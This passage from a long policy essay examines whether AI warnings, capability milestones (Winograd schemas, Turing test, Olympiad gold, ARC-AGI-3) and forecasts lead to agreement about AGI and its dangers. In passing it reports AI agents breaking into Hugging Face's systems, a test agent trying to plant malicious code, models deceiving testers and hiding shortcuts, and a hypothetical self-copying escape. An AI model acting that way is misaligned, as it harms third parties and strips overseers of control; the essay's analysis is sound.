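- **Small harms that add up.** Grok, an AI chatbot, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at one point. A rule that considers each image separately may never treat them as a serious incident.
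- **Lines in the wrong place or too vague to test.** One threshold in SB 53 is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, which leaves out many serious incidents. The AI Act's reference to fundamental rights is so broad that developers would struggle to turn it into something they can measure.
- **Harms without a clear beginning.** OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. For continuing problems like this, Gomez and colleagues suggest an alarm that goes off when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with losses from fraud.

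Their own criteria are not a complete solution, since they excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin that Gomez and colleagues classed as a near miss.

Other legal requirements apply before any harm occurs. Zhang and colleagues note that companies following the European code must define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when they might exceed their highest level. This gives officials some lead time if the estimate is honest and reasonably accurate. In China, a voluntary framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Having two lines also allows for lead time, because preparations can begin at the yellow line.

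### Preparing the response instead

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) would rely less on choosing the right trigger. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, they observe that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether a system has crossed it, can block action. They also doubt that governments can predict which AI crisis will come. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that, like Covid-19, people could spread without symptoms.

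One proposal is to start from what a government must be able to do. Planners might imagine that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented computers, then ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and whether anyone has the legal power to order the computers shut down. They don't need to know how likely this is. After repeating the exercise for many crises, they can see which abilities are useful in most of them.

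In a small trial, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 government abilities they had listed. The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy they considered. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI, they rated 12 of the 13 abilities indispensable, so lacking just one could ruin the response. Each judgment was based on at most two ratings, and they treat the results as tentative.

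In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also recommend preparing for a range of futures, but they want governments to decide in advance which observations would trigger a review of their plans. Their examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Since the only immediate result would be a review, officials could accept an early and uncertain trigger more easily than one that required them to stop an industry.

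Preparation also allows the line to be set closer to the dangerous level. Suppose a capability doubles every four months. If plans, legal powers and drills cut the response time from 12 months to four, the capability would double only once before the response was ready, so the line could be at half the dangerous level instead of one-eighth. Evidence of danger would be easier to believe at that higher level.

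## The case that alarms about AI are not credible

The companies that set capability thresholds for AI also sell the models and judge whether they have crossed those thresholds. Sceptics think this makes the companies' warnings hard to believe. Calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to customers and investors. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on an effective altruism forum, advises reading the documents that accompany a new model as advertising.

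Calls for restraint attract the same suspicion. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026, TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* replied that a slower pace suits the leading companies and their investors because it keeps challengers away. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues more broadly that the industry has set the terms of the debate. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how the news media decide who counts as an expert. People who build AI have inside knowledge of what it can do, but they know much less about how hospitals, armies or regulators will use it.

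A company's motive to exaggerate makes its warning less informative, because it might have issued the warning even without a real danger, but it doesn't make the warning false. Companies also have reasons to play down danger, because it can lead to regulation and lawsuits. Some people dismissed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a marketing stunt, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* doubts that looking powerful would have made up for looking unable to control a model. The article's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

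### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It published only a small version, because people might use the full one "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". A retrospective by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says this decision drew even more attention than the model's abilities. Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of creating hype and making its work harder to check. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved, even if they didn't think GPT-2 was especially risky.

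OpenAI released larger versions in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, says the gaps gave the company time to study the risks and benefits of each size. Meanwhile, several outside researchers wholly or partly replicated the model. One of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

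When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no actual cases of this. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size, so withholding the full model was preventing little. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

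OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-2 because it thought the model might do serious harm, and lifted the restriction after nine months of looking for harm and finding little. This didn't prove the warning false, since OpenAI hadn't said the model would do serious harm. The restriction was a reasonable way to handle an uncertain danger. But the episode showed that OpenAI would sound an alarm over a fairly weak model, and anyone judging its later alarms should take this into account.

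### From tests to the world

An AI system that seems dangerous in a test may not be dangerous in use, because test results do not always carry over. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a medical alarm that failed for this reason. The health software company Epic built a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the clues it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

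Exams can mislead in a similar way. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam. But the exam mainly tests knowledge, which language models retrieve well, so a high score is little evidence that a model can do the rest of a lawyer's work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

These examples are a reason to trust test results less, but not to assume AI is safe, since poor tests can also miss dangers.

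### Marcus on Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published a new version of its best-known graph. The graph shows how long a software task can be, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, before an AI model fails half the time. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 16 hours, and many people on social media reacted with alarm. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gave several reasons to stay calm:

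- A 50% success rate is a low bar. The figures for 80% success are much lower, and METR had none for 95% or 99%.
- The tasks all involve software, where a computer can often check the answer. They don't show that Mythos could watch a new film and discuss its plot sensibly.
- On a broader index of AI abilities, Mythos was not far above the existing trend.
- Much of the recent improvement probably came from giving models tools, such as programs that run and check code. Marcus therefore doubts that making models larger will continue the trend.
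- Growth doesn't continue forever. A baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doing so until college, an error he calls the "trillion pound baby" fallacy.

In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport similarly saw solid but incremental progress in Mythos's score of 83.1% on a cybersecurity test, compared with 66.6% for an earlier Anthropic model.

Marcus's point about reliability is a good answer to anyone who thinks Mythos can replace a software engineer, but it is less reassuring about danger, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one success. Marcus also says that the graph for 80% success has the same general shape. If the 80% figure is one-eighth of the 50% figure and both double every four months, the 80% figure is only a year behind.

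His other points also bear more on general intelligence than on danger. Mythos could be dangerous without being above the trend if the trend leads somewhere dangerous, and a cyberattack harms its victim whether or not the model used tools. The comparison with a baby shows that growth will stop but not when. We know when babies' growth slows because we have seen many of them grow up, and we have no such record for AI.

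Evidence also came from outside Anthropic. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, then fixed them. This suggests that the model's hacking ability was real, but also that defenders could benefit from it.

### The word "rogue"

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) says the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as human. The word suggests that a machine has rebelled, which can distract from the decisions of the company that built and tested it. Platformer shares this concern, but says a company can be responsible for a model it doesn't fully control.

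One way to check an alarm is to restate it without the metaphor. The Hugging Face case is still alarming when restated this way, because software that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers and OpenAI did not notice for several days. Raluca Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, warns against treating the agents as human but finds the technical explanation more troubling in some ways. A system may deceive without malice, concealing a shortcut simply because this helps its score.

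### The record of past warnings

Prospect points out that warnings of human extinction from AI are years old. Some of the people who give them have made bad predictions about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said in September 2026 that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade above 10%. He had earlier predicted that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, but the Taipei Times (2025) reported a shortage of them in the United States.

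The radiologist prediction is a reason to trust Hinton's forecasts less, although it concerned jobs, not catastrophe. The extinction forecast is much harder to check. If someone is equally inclined to believe a forecaster who puts the risk at 10% per decade and one who puts it at 0.1%, then after a decade without a catastrophe she should still give the pessimist a 47% chance of being right. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence against the pessimists, but sceptics can fairly complain that such a forecast is almost impossible to refute.

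Forecasts of smaller events are easier to judge, and pessimists have done better on these. Some pessimists expected AI systems to deceive people and break out of tests, and systems have since done both.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection, which would apply even if the tests were accurate and the testers honest. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and expect it to transform society over decades. After someone invents a method, companies have to build products with it, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics, because factories had to change their layouts to benefit from it.

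They also distinguish capability, which is how well a system performs given tasks, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A system's power depends partly on what people let it do. A model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than an identical model with access to a company's bank accounts and nobody checking its payments, even though both would score the same on a test of capability.

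In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no level of capability will suddenly transform the economy or make AI uncontrollable. They expect that AGI, unlike a nuclear explosion, will not be recognisable to everyone or have immediate effects. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to announce that they have built it. Like Yudkowsky, they doubt that people will recognise AGI when it arrives, but they think this matters much less, because its arrival would not require any particular response.

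The distinction between capability and power is weakest for hacking, a capability that a system can use to gain access nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Slow adoption also offers little protection from attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their 2026 reply to a critic, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They rely instead on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders have used these tools well. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition to AI will not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, this doesn't show that AI will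 continue to resemble past technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose basing policy on the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from many similar cases, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules, but AI forecasters have neither similar cases nor known rules to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid that, according to astronomers in early 2025, had about a 2% chance of hitting the earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. They think research might similarly show whether the risk from misaligned AI is real.

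In the meantime, they want governments to prepare to limit damage from any source, an approach they call resilience. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because this concentrates power and leaves society exposed if the restriction fails. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later reversed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

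They still support early warning systems, including ones for AI that rapidly improves itself, and advise governments to be ready to change course. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say policymakers should react nimbly to events instead of relying on the "false comfort of prediction".

### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly accurate test will produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose regulators test 1,000 AI systems, of which 20 are dangerous. The test flags 90% of the dangerous systems but also 10% of the safe ones, which comes to 18 dangerous systems and 98 safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

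An alarm is weaker evidence of danger when it comes from someone with a motive to exaggerate. If a company would raise an alarm about 45% of safe systems, its alarm increases the chance that the danger is real from 2% to only about 4%.

Dismissing every alarm from the regulators' test can be a bad policy, even though a sceptic who did so would be right nearly 85% of the time. A precaution that would prevent the whole loss from a danger is worth taking if the probability of the danger multiplied by the loss is greater than the cost of the precaution. In this example, 15.5% of alarms are real, so the loss must be more than 6.4 times the cost. Someone who acts on every alarm pays for the precaution an average of 6.4 times for each real danger.

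| Chance of danger before the alarm | Chance after the alarm | A precaution is worthwhile if the loss exceeds its cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 112 |
| 2% | 15.5% | 6.4 |
| 10% | 50% | 2 |

If the precaution prevents only half the loss, the factors in the last column double.

A 15% chance of a major cyberattack is ample reason for a few weeks of extra testing, but a worldwide ban on training advanced models is much harder to justify. At a November 2026 panel reported by Ana Maria Constantin in *DealBook AGI panel*, the entrepreneur Max Hodak said a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Narayanan and Kapoor add that restrictions could increase the danger, for instance by depriving defenders of useful AI, which would make the harm from a precaution as uncertain as the probability of the danger.

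The rule also breaks down if someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, since any probability above zero would then justify any finite cost. But we can defend most precautions without assuming infinite losses. The table is more useful for seeing which disagreements affect the decision. If the loss were 20 times the cost, two people who start at 2% and 10% would both act on the alarm, but someone who starts at 0.1% would not.

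### What would make an alarm credible

Independent testing would help most if the second test didn't share the first one's flaws, because repeating a test with the same flaws might add nothing. If another team used a different but equally accurate test and its alarm also sounded, the 15% chance would rise to 62%.

Some independent testing of AI exists as of late 2026. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack without payment from OpenAI, but it focused mostly on a single week and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation. The UK's government-funded AI Security Institute also tests advanced models and disclosed that an agent in one of its tests had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Neither organisation profits from making AI look powerful. But Csernatoni notes that how far outsiders can investigate depends on how much data the companies choose to share.

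People also have more reason to believe a warning when the speaker gives something up to make it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Resigning is good evidence that someone is sincere, though not that he is right. OpenAI also made a real sacrifice with its pauses in August, but a leading company sacrifices much less by asking its whole industry to slow down than by slowing down alone.

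Agreement between rivals is weaker evidence when they share an interest. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) notes that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all now support calls to slow AI down. Samrat X and Sharma suspect self-interest but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The three men are competitors, but all could benefit from rules that keep out newcomers. Agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from people who would lose from such rules or who had previously dismissed the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think a consensus among experts is unlikely.

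Criteria that sceptics set in advance are the least developed of the four. Etzioni's canaries are one example. Marcus predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many online work tasks an AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to persuasion tests in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly.

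These predictions could show that the sceptics had underestimated AI, but they don't commit the sceptics to supporting any particular response. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend joint research by people with opposing views. In such a project, a sceptic and a worried researcher could agree in advance on a test, a result that would count as dangerous and the precaution to take if it occurred.

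## Whether capability milestones have produced agreement

Long before companies had safety policies, people named feats that would show AGI was close. AI systems have now performed many of them. If a clear sign is possible before AGI arrives, one of these feats might have brought informed people closer to agreement.

Chess is among the oldest supposed signs that AGI is near. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no pure machine could cope with the unpredictability of a chess game, so the Turk, a chess-playing "automaton", had to be a fake. The Turk was a fake, but machines have since learned to play chess. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a reference page on AI safety, adds Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars to the list. According to the page, people never widely agreed on any of these signs, and AI systems have since done them all without most people concluding that AGI was imminent.

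### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas in 2010 as a better test of understanding than the Turing test. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." "It" means the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it mean the suitcase. A program that guesses will get about half of these sentences right, while a person should get nearly all of them. Levesque and his collaborators thought a program would need common sense to do as well as a person.

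At a 2016 competition based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, no program did much better than chance. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports scores on the standard set of 273 sentences of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The panellist who told Yudkowsky that systems would not reach 80% or 90% within two years was therefore right, but apparently only by months.

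Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque create the challenge, co-wrote this history. They concluded that solving the schemas does not show common sense, let alone intelligence. This milestone did produce some agreement, but only that it meant less than its creators had hoped.

Several critics objected to this test years before a machine passed it. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem without making progress on understanding. Another researcher asked the test's creators whether they would be convinced that a system was intelligent if it succeeded at the challenge and nothing else. A cynic might say that people always lose respect for a test once a machine passes it, but nobody can have invented these early objections to explain the result away, so they deserve more weight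 than objections made afterwards.

### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine could show intelligence by passing for a person in a typed conversation. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people.

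The next version of the test was harder for the machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge talk to a person and a machine at the same time and then choose which was the person. They analysed 1,023 of these games. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to act like a shy 19-year-old who used slang and knew about internet culture, but only 36% of the time without that persona.

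Jones and Bergen say GPT-4.5 passed, but they describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a machine seems, not a direct measure of its intelligence. Their data support this. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and judges who identified someone as human because they *didn't* know something were unusually likely to be right. The successful persona prompt also included instructions not to claim wide knowledge of the world, so GPT-4.5 may have passed partly by hiding the abilities that would be the best evidence of AGI. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, convinced judges 23% of the time, about as often as the modern model GPT-4o. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because they believed an AI would not be so rude.

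The result has since become evidence for two opposite conclusions. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego describes a 2026 article in *Nature* in which four academics there, led by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, argued that current language models already are AGI. They set out three levels of evidence:

- Ordinary conversation and basic literacy, which they call the Turing-test level.
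- Expert performance, such as an Olympiad gold medal and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields.
- Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

They think the best models have reached the first two levels and that requiring the third would be unfair, since we don't require it of people.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that success on tests is a poor guide to general intelligence. They cited Eugene Goostman, a chatbot reported years earlier to have passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. They also cited an experiment in which pigeons learned to tell whether photographs contained people, even photographs they had never seen, though nobody infers from this that pigeons can reason abstractly.

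The pigeons show that one skill can have a simple cause. The example is less helpful for a single system with thousands of different skills, because a separate simple cause for each is implausible. But more conversation tests can't resolve the reply's more practical objection, that models fail when real situations differ slightly from their tests.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Christiano wrote that losing the bet would be fairly significant evidence that powerful AI was nearer, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to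 40%.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced a score of 35 out of 42. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

The bet is a rare case of two informed people saying in advance how a milestone should change their minds, and the implied change was modest. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. Even after his larger revision, Christiano would still think transformative AI by 2040 was less likely than not.

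*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* uses an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as its standard example of a possible alarm, if people agreed that AGI would follow soon after. A Google DeepMind AI came within one point of gold in 2024, and the page noted that there was no consensus that one more point would make AGI imminent. AI systems scored high enough for gold in 2025, and there was still no such consensus.

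Much of the discussion concerned how general the winning systems were. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, called the medal a "longstanding grand challenge in AI" and said that the model had worked without tools or the internet. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes as most impressive OpenAI's claim that it had used only general-purpose techniques and had not built the model for the Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describes Google's entry as a custom research model. Yudkowsky had drawn the same distinction between AlphaGo and Deep Blue. People outside the companies had to rely on the companies' own accounts of how they had built these experimental models.

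Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* warned that the results most likely to generate hype might not be the ones that revealed something new.

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize is a foundation that tries to measure the gap between AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and win in as few actions as possible. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who had no special skill at puzzles.

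An AI model plays such a game through software called a harness, which passes the model's moves to the game and controls what the model remembers. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal setup. OpenAI objected to this setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026). After every move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest entries. OpenAI changed both settings, so the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

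Five weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize had tested the model with both setups on a separate set of games, and published the results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second setup, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
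| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its best score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", leaving almost no room for a higher score. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for calling the model AGI was lacking, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

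Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which admits that it made this comparison too, explains that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold difference.

The Standard harness score is better for comparing models, because each gets the same help. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. But the adapter score is a better guide to what a model could do in use, or how dangerous it might be, since any developer can turn on the same features. OpenAI's objection to the Standard harness has some force here, because we would not test a person's intelligence by making her forget her reasoning after every move.

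The high score may reflect Astra's own ability less than it seems to. TNW reports that Nvidia built a software harness that took Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model, from 30.2% to clearing every level. If good software can do this for other models, part of the sudden jump came from the software.

Astra was also much less dominant on other tests. By OpenAI's own launch figures, it completed only 41.4% of AutomationBench, a test of professional work. It scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's broad index, the same as its predecessor. TNW also reported *Fortune*'s finding that OpenAI had changed five published metrics after the launch, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Such revisions make a company's results easier to dismiss, even when there is an innocent explanation.

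This episode fits Yudkowsky's claim that every sign will be arguable. The test had published rules and a numerical score, yet people disagreed the same day about what the result meant. The disagreement was narrower than the headlines suggested, since both organisations accept both numbers and regard Astra as a large advance. ARC Prize had expected that people would go on needing fewer actions than AI to solve unfamiliar games. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize acknowledged this. The evidence changed expert opinion on that question, but not on whether AGI had arrived.

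ARC Prize also kept to its original standard. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. For the same reason, the test could never have worked as an alarm. ARC Prize intends to replace each version with a harder one once AI masters it. The series might eventually give a different kind of sign, if its designers could no longer invent tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. That would probably become apparent only gradually, and perhaps too late to be a warning.

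### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, could no longer separate the best models at about the same time. When Epoch AI launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. Its predecessor had already scored 83%, so most of the gain came before Astra.

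OpenAI immediately turned to evidence from research, announcing that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The best previous bound was 240, and before that it had been 246 for more than a decade.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues had argued in their reply that AI's earlier proofs of open problems mostly recombined known techniques, and that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. The result on primes might also recombine known techniques, but lack of attention is a much less plausible explanation for a bound that mathematicians had been trying to improve. OpenAI says only that the model helped, so it is unclear how much of the work it did.

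Capability milestones can narrow a disagreement even when neither side gives up its conclusion, as the change in sceptics' objections shows. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagined sceptics objecting, shortly before AGI, that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. Few sceptics would rely on either objection now. Quattrociocchi and colleagues instead point to AI's lack of lasting goals, trouble with long chains of reasoning, and dependence on people to set up tasks and correct mistakes. These objections are harder for AI to overcome than the old ones, and they may be right.

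### Five meanings of AGI

Part of the disagreement is about the word itself.

| Source | What counts as AGI or human-level AI | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Broad and deep ability comparable to that of an individual person | Yes |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Flexible, reliable ability in new environments, with goals of its own | No |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Not on current evidence |
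| Sarma and colleagues | Doing most economically valuable work at least as well as people | Forecasts differ |
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines that outperform people at every task | Not yet |

Someone who accepts every score in this section could still answer yes under the first definition and no under the last. The first is much easier to meet because no individual can do every task.

Agreeing on a definition would help less than we might hope. Sarma and colleagues found that people still disagree substantially when they share the same definitions and information. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be.

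### Forecasts have moved more than they have converged

Forecasts allow a more direct check, because researchers can ask people the same question repeatedly. In their surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have repeated the two questions Yudkowsky discussed, one about every task and one about every occupation. The table combines the 2016 answers with the later ones Sarma and colleagues report.

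| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2060 | About 2137 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for tasks did not change between 2016 and 2022, although AI systems solved Winograd schemas in that time. Researchers may have considered this evidence and still kept the same date, because a forecast should not change if progress is about as fast as expected. The 13-year jump between 2022 and 2023 suggests that something surprised them.

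The dates are not very reliable, because the forecasts for tasks and occupations are still almost as inconsistent as when Yudkowsky criticised them. Rewording a question without changing any definition can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Comparing successive editions avoids much of this problem if the wording stays the same.

The median forecast can shift a lot without forecasters coming much closer to agreement. Suppose three researchers expect AGI in 2035, 2060 and 2150, and a year later they expect it in 2030, 2047 and 2140. The median is now 13 years earlier, but the earliest and latest forecasts are still 110 years apart. So the surveys' finding that opinion moved doesn't by itself show that it converged.

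Forecasts from different groups suggest that capability milestones have not produced agreement about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. The estimate from the latest large survey was still 2047, though its answers dated from 2023 and might be earlier now. Language models drafted most of this RAND report under human direction, which is a reason to rely on its figures more than on its interpretations. Nearly all the forecasts had shifted earlier. On Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, the expected wait had fallen from about 50 years to about five. As of July 2026, the site listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version, a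 difference of about four years due to the definition alone.

These methods are not fully independent, because forecasters read one another and watch the same demonstrations. The shared shift in their forecasts is still evidence that AI progressed faster than most people had expected, but it does not amount to the common knowledge that Yudkowsky said would be missing.

### What changed opinion instead

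The largest change in opinion came around OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third surveys in the table. Nobody had named the product as a sign of AGI. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that some people saw it as a partial alarm, because it made the public more aware of what AI could do and was followed by a significant increase in attention to AI safety. OpenAI had adapted ChatGPT from an existing model, so it was not a great technical leap, but millions of people could try it and knew that others were doing the same. Grace had suggested that a change in the social situation would do more than a technical advance, and ChatGPT is a good example. It can't explain the whole shift in the surveys, because OpenAI also released the more capable GPT-4 before the 2023 edition.

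Public opinion in the United States changed at about the same time. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023 and 50% in 2025. Concern rose sharply in the months after ChatGPT's release, then levelled off while AI passed a Turing test and approached Olympiad gold. The question covers worries about jobs and privacy as well as catastrophe, so the results don't measure how many people fear AGI.

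In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected researchers. No accident or test result had forced them to sign. The statement let anyone who was worried cite people with more authority, as Grace thought Stephen Hawking had done on a smaller scale.

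The statement got so many signatures partly because it left out almost everything people disagree about. It did not say when the danger would come, how likely it was or what anyone should do. The companies whose leaders signed it went on building more capable models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign and continued to dismiss the fear of extinction.

The statement still counts against one of Yudkowsky's predictions. He expected the heads of major AI groups to call worrying about extinction foolish almost until AGI was complete, but within six years three of the most important had publicly said the opposite. Another of his predictions is still open. He thought that saying AGI might be ten years away would become respectable only very shortly before AGI arrived. It is respectable now, so if AGI still hasn't arrived in the late 2030s, this prediction will also have been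 wrong.

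## Whether real AI incidents have led to action

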